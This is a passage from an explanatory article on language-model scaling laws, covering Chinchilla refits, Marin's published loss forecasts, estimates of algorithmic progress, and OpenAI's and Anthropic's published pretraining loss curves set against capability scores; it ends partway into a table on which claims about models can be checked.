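For a model in the range of the original experiments, the unrounded fit and the refit agree. At Chinchilla's size, their predicted losses are 0.05 apart. For the model in the third row, which would take about 120 times Grok 4's training compute, they are 0.11 apart, mostly because of the difference in E, the loss floor. These differences matter because there is so little loss left to remove. Chinchilla was 0.23 above the floor by DeepMind's constants but only 0.16 by the refit, so correcting the fitting error removes nearly a third of the remaining room for improvement. Even the refit isn't very stable, since including five odd runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had left out raises E from 1.82 to 1.89.

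The advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data has held up better. At Chinchilla's scale, DeepMind's faulty constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter. The refit implies about 20, which matches DeepMind's two other methods and the ratio it used to train Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis against various changes and also confirmed the advice. But the advice is easier to get right than the floor, because researchers can train models of several sizes with the same amount of compute and see which does best.

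### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

Chinchilla overturned an earlier scaling law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. DeepMind found that model size and tokens should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. GPT-3 and several later models followed OpenAI's rule, so they were too large for the amount of text they trained on.

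Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found out why the two laws differed. They used more than 900 training runs, all with models of under a billion parameters. The quantity in dispute was the exponent x in

best model size ∝ compute^x.

Kaplan and colleagues' raw results gave 0.88 (they later adjusted it to 0.73), and DeepMind's gave 0.50. Porian and colleagues first copied OpenAI's setup and got 0.84. Then they corrected one thing at a time:

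- OpenAI had not counted the computation in the network's last layer. Counting it brought the exponent down to 0.71.
- Training starts with a warmup, in which the updates to the weights gradually get larger. OpenAI's warmup was too long for small models. Shortening it gave 0.60.
- DeepMind had suspected the learning-rate schedule, meaning how the updates shrink again later in training. Correcting that made little difference (0.57).
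- Choosing the batch size and other optimizer settings separately for each model size gave 0.50, even without the corrected schedule.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives an overlapping explanation. It attributes much of the difference to OpenAI's leaving some parameters out of its count while working with small models. When Pearce and Song simulated DeepMind's study under those conditions, they got exponents close to OpenAI's.

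Each of these mistakes had a larger effect on small models. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the last layer understated the computation by roughly 10% for the larger models but by 90% for the smallest. An error of the same percentage at every size would not have changed the exponent. This uneven error changed the slope of the line, which made OpenAI's predictions less accurate the further it extended the line.

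So small experiments can mislead, but researchers also used small experiments, of a size that a university can run, to find the mistake. Finding such mistakes is easier when the original paper describes its methods fully, but *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws and found that they often left out details needed to replicate their conclusions.

### Curves that fit equally well

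Even with the bugs fixed, several curves can fit the same runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of runs from the literature, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. For each set, they fitted the formula in the standard way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest run. Within each set, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves.

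Some of this is due to the standard fitting program, which missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. But a better program would not be enough. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that both had a fitting error within 1% of the minimum but differed 75-fold in compute.

These are the extremes among curves that fit, not typical forecasting errors. They also look worse in compute than in loss, because a forecast can be close on the loss and still be badly wrong about the compute needed to reach it. By the Chinchilla refit, ten times more compute removes only about a third of the loss above the floor, if the developer splits it well between model size and training data. Around Chinchilla's size, lowering the loss by 1% therefore takes about twice the compute.

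### Forecasts published in advance

A better test of extrapolation is to publish a forecast of a large run's results before starting the run. Fully open projects such as Olmo and Marin can do this in public. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024.

Marin's first large forecast concerned a set of models called Delphi. The team trained small models on budgets of 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and used them to predict the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens, which took 300 times the compute of the largest small run. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page that accompanies one of the smaller models.

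Because Marin released the data, others could check how much the predictions depended on the choice of curve. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting seven larger Delphi runs from 81 small ones. The plain Chinchilla formula was off by 0.149 on average, about the same as the gap between Chinchilla's loss and its floor in the refit. Marin's own forecast was off by 0.018. A machine-learning model that corrected the formula's errors was off by 0.009, but its developers already had the actual results to compare it with. Its error on the largest run was 0.032.

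Marin then switched to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and trained two of them with about 10^23 FLOP each. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that both finished within 1% of the predicted loss. This is good evidence that the recipe behaves predictably but weaker evidence about efficiency, since a 1% error in loss at this scale could correspond to a nearly twofold difference in compute.

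Marin's next model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. It finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on November 5, 2026. By the 6ND rule, this took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/200 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing. When the run started, Marin published a forecast of the model's loss on a standard collection of test text, based on runs 300 times smaller. In September, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the run was matching its predictions so closely that it was almost boring.

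This forecast is a less strict test than Delphi's, because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls the forecast a lower bound on performance for that reason. If the model did better than forecast, the curve might have been wrong or the changes made during training might have helped.

Marin's openness is also useful to people who don't care about its forecasts. To decide how much of each kind of text to train on, the team did just over 1,000 small runs with different mixtures and used them to predict benchmark scores. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) links to the data sources, the processing code and the results of these runs. A skeptic can redo the analysis or try a mixture that Marin overlooked.

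### How much progress comes from better methods?

The formula assumes a fixed training method, but developers keep finding methods that reach the same loss or benchmark score with less compute. Better methods could keep improving models even if adding compute helped little. Outsiders can measure part of this improvement by training models with old and new methods and comparing the results.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this for the years 2019 to 2025. For each year they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the text ranged from web pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered web crawl. Patel and Han trained different combinations of recipe and text with up to 10^19 FLOP, which takes about seven hours on one H100 at 40% utilization. They could not fairly compare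 losses because the models had learned from different kinds of text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10^19 FLOP, better data was worth as much as 12.0 times more compute, and better model recipes as much as 3.7 times more. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44-fold in six years. Patel and Han warn that the benchmarks are noisy. The results may also overstate the gain from data, because some newer collections use filters trained to pick text that improves models' performance. If those filters were developed on similar question-and-answer tests, part of the 12-fold gain may be better preparation for the benchmarks.

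An earlier estimate of progress was much higher. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 instead of training their own. They fitted a version of the scaling law in which model size and data become more effective each year, and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Over six years, that rate would give a gain of about 500-fold, more than ten times Patel and Han's figure. The two studies cover different years and use different tests. Ho and colleagues also included far larger models, so their estimate could include improvements that don't work at 10^19 FLOP. They left the floor, E, out of most versions of their formula because they could not estimate it well from their data.

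Magic, a startup that builds AI for programming, has made the boldest recent claim. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), it says that its method needs less than a tenth of the compute of the leading open-weight models. It reports matching the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the operations, at a cost of around $0.5 million. Magic has a commercial interest in this claim because, as it admits, it doesn't have 100,000 chips, and its prospects depend on persuading investors and recruits that a better method can make up for that.

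Magic's comparison is more careful than most. Magic measured loss per byte of text, so that differences in how models split text into tokens wouldn't matter, and removed test documents that overlapped with its training data. It also had another company, Fireworks, check the figures for the competing models, but not Magic's own. The programming tests used Magic's code and private code acquired from other startups, which outsiders can't get. The advantage also varied widely between competitors. On mathematical reasoning, Magic's method was 127 times more efficient than DeepSeek V4 Pro's, but only 15 times more efficient than Nvidia's method for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

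Some of Magic's advantage may come from a difference in aims. Developers of widely used models often train a smaller model on far more text than the formula recommends, because a smaller model costs less to run. Their training therefore looks inefficient when only training compute is counted. A tenfold gain seems possible, but almost all the evidence for it comes from Magic, which benefits from the claim. Magic could settle much of the question by releasing a model and its recipe.

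### Improvements that appear only at scale

The main objection to these experiments is that a method can fail in small models but work in large ones, or the other way around. If so, a university with a few GPUs could test many ideas and discard the most important one.

Improvements found in small training runs don't always carry over to larger ones. Ho and colleagues point out that LSTMs, an older type of network, can be more efficient than transformers at small scale, so someone who had compared only tiny models might have rejected the design behind nearly every current language model. Magic, which relies on small experiments, found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better-tuned settings lowered the loss considerably in small runs but made little difference in larger ones, while the corrected learning-rate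 schedule helped at every size.

Patel and Han expect their own result to change with scale. A small model can store little of what it learns, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large one has room to learn from mediocre text too, and strict filtering would leave so little text that it would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han also think efficiency is the wrong measure of what model research has achieved, because many of the most important changes made it possible to train large models at all. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure the benefit of preventing a failure that happens only at 10^25.

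Marin ran into such a failure when it trained a model with 32 billion parameters using a recipe that had worked well at 8 billion. Most of the recipe carried over, but according to Marin's account of the run, the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps into training, and the team had to change the network's design partway through.

Researchers may be able to find such problems in small models by training them at more extreme settings. Dial's team had a small model that seemed fine at the normal learning rate. When the team raised the rate for one part of the model by 20%, the largest spikes in the training signal grew from about 6 times the typical size to about 60 times. The team changed how it trained that part before starting the 535-billion-parameter run.

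Researchers can also test an idea at several sizes and see whether its advantage grows or shrinks. This works for large effects, but small ones are hard to detect. Suppose a new method makes no difference at 10^19 FLOP but raises both exponents in the refitted Chinchilla formula by 0.02. At Grok 4's scale, it would help as much as using 2.7 times more compute. But 0.02 is also the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues found for each exponent from 240 runs. Training the old and new methods side by side gives a more precise comparison, but detecting the difference would still take a careful series of runs.

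A third reply is that Marin's forecasts succeeded across a 300-fold increase in compute. Such forecasts should fail more often if large models regularly behaved in ways that small ones showed no sign of. But each forecast tests only one recipe, so it doesn't show whether a different recipe that looked worse in the small runs would have done better at the larger scale.

In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues compare training methods by where their loss would level off with unlimited compute and a fixed amount of text, instead of by their loss at some budget. In the formula, this floor is E + B/D^b, because more compute can enlarge the model but can't add data. They found that the best setting for weight decay, which keeps a model's weights from growing too large, was 30 times higher than standard practice. So a developer who ran short of text and saw the loss stop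 improving might have been limited by its settings rather than its data. But Kim and colleagues also have to estimate the floor from runs that don't reach it, and the Chinchilla fits went wrong at that same step.

Small training runs are better evidence for optimism about scaling than for pessimism. A method that helps at five sizes in a row will probably help at the next, but a curve that flattens is evidence about only one recipe on one kind of data, and someone may find a better recipe.

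### Why a smooth loss does not mean smooth abilities

Even someone who could forecast a model's loss perfectly would not know what the model can do. Suppose that a problem takes ten equally hard steps and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 50% of the time, it solves about 0.1% of such problems. At 70% per step it solves 3%, at 90% it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. The skill at each step may have improved gradually with compute, but someone who looked only at the final answers would see almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

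The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which are irrelevant to any given ability. If one token in a thousand is the crucial step in an argument, and a larger model assigns those tokens a probability of 50% instead of a smaller model's 1%, the average loss falls by only 0.004. For a model with a loss of around 2, that is 0.2%, the size of the error in Marin's best forecast.

Marin predicts benchmark scores in two steps. It first uses compute to predict a measure that changes gradually, such as the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and then converts this measure into a score. Two steps are necessary because Delphi models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP score close to chance on the benchmarks, even while these probabilities steadily improve.

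The second step is the weak point, because models that all score at chance don't show how high the probability must rise before the score does. Marin takes the conversion from other models, some of which already do well on the benchmark. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests the two-step method and states that this version needs reference models that are already better than the largest model in the forecast. Outsiders can therefore predict when their own model will gain an ability that stronger open-weight models have, but they can't use the method for an ability that no available model has yet. Arguments about the limits of scaling are usually about abilities of that second kind. *Hinted Scaling Laws* also finds that the gradual measure follows a much less regular pattern in post-trained models.

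That last problem is serious because much of the recent progress in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, which the Chinchilla formula does not cover. There is little published evidence on how reinforcement learning scales, and some of the most striking comes from companies describing their own models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports long, log-linear gains, meaning that each doubling of compute adds about the same number of points. OpenAI's charts for o1 show a similar pattern. The line must eventually bend, since no score can exceed 100%, but the straight part doesn't show where it will bend or whether better scores on the trained problems carry over to different ones.

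Outsiders have tested the basic idea on small models, as they did after DeepSeek published R1, but making the equivalent of Marin's pretraining forecasts is harder. Feuer, who works on Marin, says in *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) that the open software for reinforcement learning is less mature than what the leading companies use, and that there is very little good public data for it. After post-training, Snowball, one of the two Marin models that finished within 1% of their predicted loss, was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size.

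## What have the companies' own loss curves shown about scaling?

For two years, outsiders argued about whether pretraining had reached a limit without seeing the losses of the largest models, which were the most relevant numbers. OpenAI published its losses on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4. Neither curve has leveled off. But both companies plotted loss against time, not training compute, so the curves do not show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

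### The plateau dispute

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had leveled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted a few days later that "there is no wall."

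OpenAI released Orion, its largest model so far, as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o, yet much cheaper reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics and programming. People who suspected a plateau took this as confirmation, since OpenAI had apparently used far more compute for a modest gain. Others replied that GPT-4.5 had not gone through the reinforcement learning that produces long reasoning, so the fair comparison was with GPT-4o, which it beat in both mathematics and factual knowledge.

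Both sides argued from benchmark scores, prices and remarks by insiders. Scaling laws predict loss from training compute, and outsiders knew neither figure for GPT-4.5. Anyone could pay to re-test the model, but the results couldn't show whether its loss had fallen as far as OpenAI would have expected from earlier models.

### OpenAI's 13 models

The first real data came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure for safety standards, including limits on how fast they advance. He published OpenAI's numbers as a first step, while acknowledging that competitors would learn more about where the company stood.

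OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's recent models. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model.

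These values are easier to picture as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss:

- GPT-3.5: e^0.99 ≈ 2.69
- GPT-6.2 Astra: e^0.761 ≈ 2.14

GPT-3.5's predictions of the next token in code were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and GPT-6.2 Astra's were as uncertain as a choice among 2.1. Both numbers are low because much of any program is punctuation and repeated names, which are easy to predict.

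This small drop in loss adds up over a long text. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.761 means giving the correct token about 1.16 times as much probability on average, which makes the correct text about three million times as likely over 100 tokens. Pachocki prefers to describe pretraining as building a compressor, because a model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in fewer bits. GPT-6.2 Astra could store OpenAI's code in 16% less space than GPT-4.

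The losses also help explain why GPT-4.5 looked like the start of a plateau. Its loss of 0.876 was about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's, while GPT-4's was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the time that each 0.5 step in the version number had meant roughly ten times more pretraining compute. If so, the second tenfold increase reduced the loss by less than half as much as the first.

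Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the loss that remains above the floor. If every improvement is 0.425 times the previous one (0.034 ÷ 0.08), all the improvements after GPT-3.5 add up to

0.08 ÷ (1 − 0.425) ≈ 0.14,

which puts the floor at about 0.85. Someone who had these three losses in early 2025 could have concluded that GPT-4.5 was within 0.03 of the best possible result. GPT-6.2 Astra is already 0.09 below that supposed floor. The calculation is crude, since it uses three rounded values and a rule of thumb about compute. But it shows how a real slowdown within one series of models can look like a limit on pretraining in general, as with the small-scale fits that put the floor in the wrong place.

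Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that OpenAI's data support his argument since 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become boring compared with reinforcement learning. He is right that pretraining is still improving, but how quickly is harder to judge.

### How sharp is the bend?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, analyzed the data within two days. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before that point and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times faster. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit.

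METR now gives a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The range is wide partly because the earlier losses don't lie close to a line. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, slightly more than the first line falls in the whole period up to February 2026. It then changed little for a long time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5. Most of the improvement since GPT-4 therefore came between April and November 2026, and only a few models show it.

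The steep line also can't continue for long. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from the unreleased model's 0.732, it would reach zero in less than five years, and no model can predict code perfectly. The curve shows that the lowest possible loss on this code is below 0.732, but not how far below.

Several people asked whether the bend is real. Mowshowitz reports one concern, that OpenAI's newer models split text into tokens differently. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tokenizer called cl100k. GPT-4o introduced o200k, which has about twice as many different tokens and can split the same code into fewer, longer pieces. Each piece is then harder to predict, so the average loss per token goes up even if the model is just as good.

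If o200k needed 10% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, and OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.81 with the old tokenizer. That would be a large improvement on GPT-4 instead of a tiny one. The switch could therefore have made progress in 2024 look smaller than it was. But it can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI has since moved to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

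OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, which makes tiny differences in loss, such as 0.904 against 0.902, less reliable. The trend is less affected because OpenAI tested every model on the same code, so an unusually difficult file would raise all the losses.

A more serious worry is that the test text is code. The philosopher Toby Ord, who suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, objects that recent models train more heavily on code. They could have become much better at predicting OpenAI's code without improving as much on other text. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the test code, later models trained on similar output would also predict it more easily.

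Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives some evidence against Ord's objection. He calculated the losses of open-weight models on three mixtures of text newer than their training data: web pages, code, and miscellaneous material. The losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, so a model that was good at predicting code was usually good at predicting web pages too. However, each mixture combined three datasets, and the correlations between single datasets were not always as strong. OpenAI used one sample from one company's codebase, and only OpenAI can test its models on something else.

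The dates are also a problem, because OpenAI placed each model at its release or evaluation date, which can be months after pretraining ended. It gave o1 and o3 their own points, though their losses of 0.904 and 0.902 are practically the same as GPT-4o's. Most likely, OpenAI built all three on the same pretrained model or on nearly identical ones. Part of the flat stretch would then reflect one pretraining result released three times, rather than a failure of larger runs. GPT-4.5, a larger run from the same period, had a lower loss.

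None of these objections eliminates the fall of more than 0.1 within one year, but together they make the comparison with earlier years much less certain. A figure like "seven times faster" depends heavily on how much pretraining improved before 2026, and that part of the chart has the most problems.

### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki by publishing losses for his own company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He disagrees with Pachocki about how useful loss would be as a limit.

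机器之心 lists the values from Anthropic's chart. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had 0.279. In 2026 the loss fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Fable 5 had the same loss as Mythos Preview, which fits the earlier inference that Mythos was the model behind it.

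*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Claude's loss of 0.237 therefore doesn't show that it predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761. The unit alone can make a large difference. If an average token has four characters, a loss of 0.76 per token is the same as 0.19 per character. One company's code may also be more repetitive, and so easier to predict, than another's.

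Percentage drops in loss are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's loss has fallen by 24% since Claude 1 and OpenAI's by 23% since GPT-3.5, but these similar figures are weak evidence of similar progress. The part of the loss that no model can remove is different for each test set, and nobody knows how large it is for either company's.

Anthropic's curve also seems to steepen in 2026, but METR finds this less clear than for OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. According to the values in 机器之心, the loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and the last of the three Sonnets, and by 0.025 a year from then until Mythos Preview. That is a modest increase in the rate of decline, though the second average could hide a sharper bend in 2025 or early 2026.

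The curve looks steeper with the three internal models on Anthropic's chart, which had losses of 0.238 in August, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. From Mythos Preview to the last of these, the loss fell by about 0.043 a year. But switching from released models to internal ones makes the curve look steeper at the end, because the internal models' dates don't include the wait before release. In August, when Anthropic had an internal model at 0.238, its best released models were still at about 0.25. METR avoided this problem in its analysis of OpenAI by leaving out the internal model.

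### Same loss, different abilities

Kaplan's main criticism of loss as a measure is that it does not capture what reinforcement learning adds. To show this, Anthropic compared the losses with scores on AECI, its in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives some of the loss and score pairs that 机器之心 reports. Losses are comparable only within one company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
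|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points below it. Epoch AI's own version of the index gives o3 a similar score of 147 and o1 about 143, so Anthropic's index has no quirk that favors one side. Comparisons between the companies are less fair because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models as the public gets them.

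These pairs help settle the argument about GPT-4.5. Pretraining made it better at predicting text than any earlier OpenAI model, and it scored ten points above GPT-4o. It seemed disappointing largely because OpenAI had meanwhile found a cheaper way to make even larger gains. Mowshowitz concludes that, GPT-4.5 aside, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

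Long reasoning and low loss seem to be separate advantages. OpenAI found that letting a model reason before it predicts does not reduce its perplexity, according to overfeed.news. A model may need thousands of tokens of reasoning to solve a difficult programming problem, but that reasoning apparently doesn't help it predict the next few characters of someone else's program.

Loss can also change without any change in useful ability. 机器之心 reports several causes that Kaplan gives, such as how quickly a developer shrinks the updates near the end of training, or whether the test text has a different format from the training text. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, because it gives Z a probability of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

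How much do models improve while their loss stays the same? Ivanov estimated this for 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He calculated the loss of each pretrained model, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted this formula to the ECI scores of the finished models:

ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date.

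The constant c, the yearly gain in ECI among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so roughly half of the progress, 52% (35% to 75%), did not depend on a lower loss.

The formula fits well, explaining 90% of the variation in scores, but the 52% is uncertain because newer models usually have lower losses too, and with only 19 models it's hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of loss. The constant c also includes everything else that changed over those 18 months. If developers got better at preparing their models for public benchmarks, as the larger lag on private tests suggests, some of the 6.9 points would reflect that preparation rather than general ability. When Ivanov changed the analysis more drastically, for example by using only one company's models, the result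 moved more but stayed within his error bars.

He also doubts that the result carries over to closed models. It doesn't seem to hold for every period in the companies' own numbers. OpenAI gained 22 AECI points at nearly constant loss in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic gained about ten points in the eight months between its first and third Sonnets. Both rates are more than twice Ivanov's 6.9 points a year. His sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-time gain from adding long reasoning to a model that had none.

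### Why capability scores did not jump in 2026

If OpenAI's loss really began to fall several times faster in 2026, one would expect its models' abilities to improve faster too. METR found no such speedup at that time in the ECI or the METR Capability Index.

Three METR researchers offered an explanation on December 5, in a research note that had received less review than METR's full reports. According to Techkoll's summary, they hypothesize that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer. Progress in the second ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. The balance between the two abilities has varied across OpenAI's models over time, and both indices let models use many output tokens.

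For example, suppose an index rises 14 points a year for two years. In the first year, 12 points come from better use of long reasoning and 2 from lower loss. In the second, 5 come from long reasoning and 9 from lower loss. The index would show a straight line even though the loss curve had bent sharply.

Some indirect support for this comes from OpenAI, which has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, according to 机器之心. If METR's researchers are right, tests that allow only short answers should show faster improvement in 2026 than tests that allow long ones. Outsiders could check this with released models if the companies let them limit or turn off reasoning.

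The explanation works only if progress on long reasoning slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. That may be a coincidence, or OpenAI may have moved chips and researchers from long reasoning to pretraining. A simpler possibility is that a lower loss on OpenAI's code now brings less general ability than it used to, as we would expect if Ord is right about the test set.

The two companies' capability trends don't closely follow their losses either. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts running since 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that each company's ECI scores sped up once, to roughly double their earlier pace. This happened in 2024 for OpenAI, when its loss was almost flat, and in late 2025 for Anthropic. nostalgebraist suggests that both accelerations came from the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic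 reached later. That would also fit the table, where reinforcement learning changed the scores but not the loss.

### More compute, or better methods?

OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka says he would still love to see it plotted against training compute. Without that version, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the 2026 models got their lower losses from ten times more compute or from better methods with the same compute. A falling loss curve is often taken as evidence that scaling works, meaning that larger training runs keep producing better models, but this chart alone doesn't show that.

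Partial evidence from Anthropic suggests that its progress comes more from methods than from compute. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that people tend to overestimate how much compute its models need. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

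This makes it less likely that Anthropic lowered its loss mainly through larger runs. Epoch AI roughly estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so a model under 10^26 used less than three times as much. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, tripling compute removes less than a fifth of the loss above the floor, which is the part no model can remove. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's total loss, which includes the floor, fell by 15%. More compute could explain that drop only if the floor were close to zero. If Fable 5.2 is one of the models under 10^26 FLOP, better methods and data probably caused most of the drop.

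Epoch AI derived its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores, so this calculation could be well off. McCandlish's statement also supports Anthropic's public position. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for their rules on frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10^25. The statement may still be true, but outsiders have no way to check it.

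Kaplan even thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier with no single training run above 10^26 FLOP. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. So competing may not get any cheaper for outsiders, even if individual runs stop growing.

OpenAI has said less about compute. It wrote that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027, which implies that it credits the 2026 improvement largely to new methods. Timing may also have contributed. OpenAI concentrated on reasoning models in 2024 and 2025, and several of them had nearly the same pretraining loss. Pretraining improvements could have accumulated during that time, then reached users together once the company had enough new chips for large runs. If so, the steep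 part of the curve is partly delayed progress, and the average pace since GPT-4 is a better guide to the future than the pace since February.

Another possible cause is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research itself. This cause would be more likely to last, but the best evidence on it is also private. When METR studied the question inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

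The losses have the same problem. OpenAI and Anthropic chose the test text, ran the measurements and decided which models to show. An expensive run that went badly and never led to a product would probably not appear on either chart. Such an omission would matter less for the claim that loss is still falling, which needs only the successful runs, than for any claim about how reliably a larger run succeeds. Google has not published a comparable curve, so the evidence covers two companies.

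The release dates of the next few models should help distinguish these explanations. If METR's steep line continues from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI will release a model with a loss of 0.70 around April 2027. If the 2026 models mostly used up a stock of delayed improvements, that model should come considerably later. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, though nothing in the chart explains why they should appear there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would come at which loss.

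## Which claims can be checked from a model's output alone?

Anyone can check some of what a closed model produces, such as a proof or a working program, without knowing how the model works, but only the company can measure the model's loss on its own private text. In November 2026, mathematicians took about a day to confirm an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. Their checks showed that the proof is correct, but not how often the model succeeds at such problems or why.

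### Five kinds of claim

Claims about a model's abilities differ in how much evidence they need.

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
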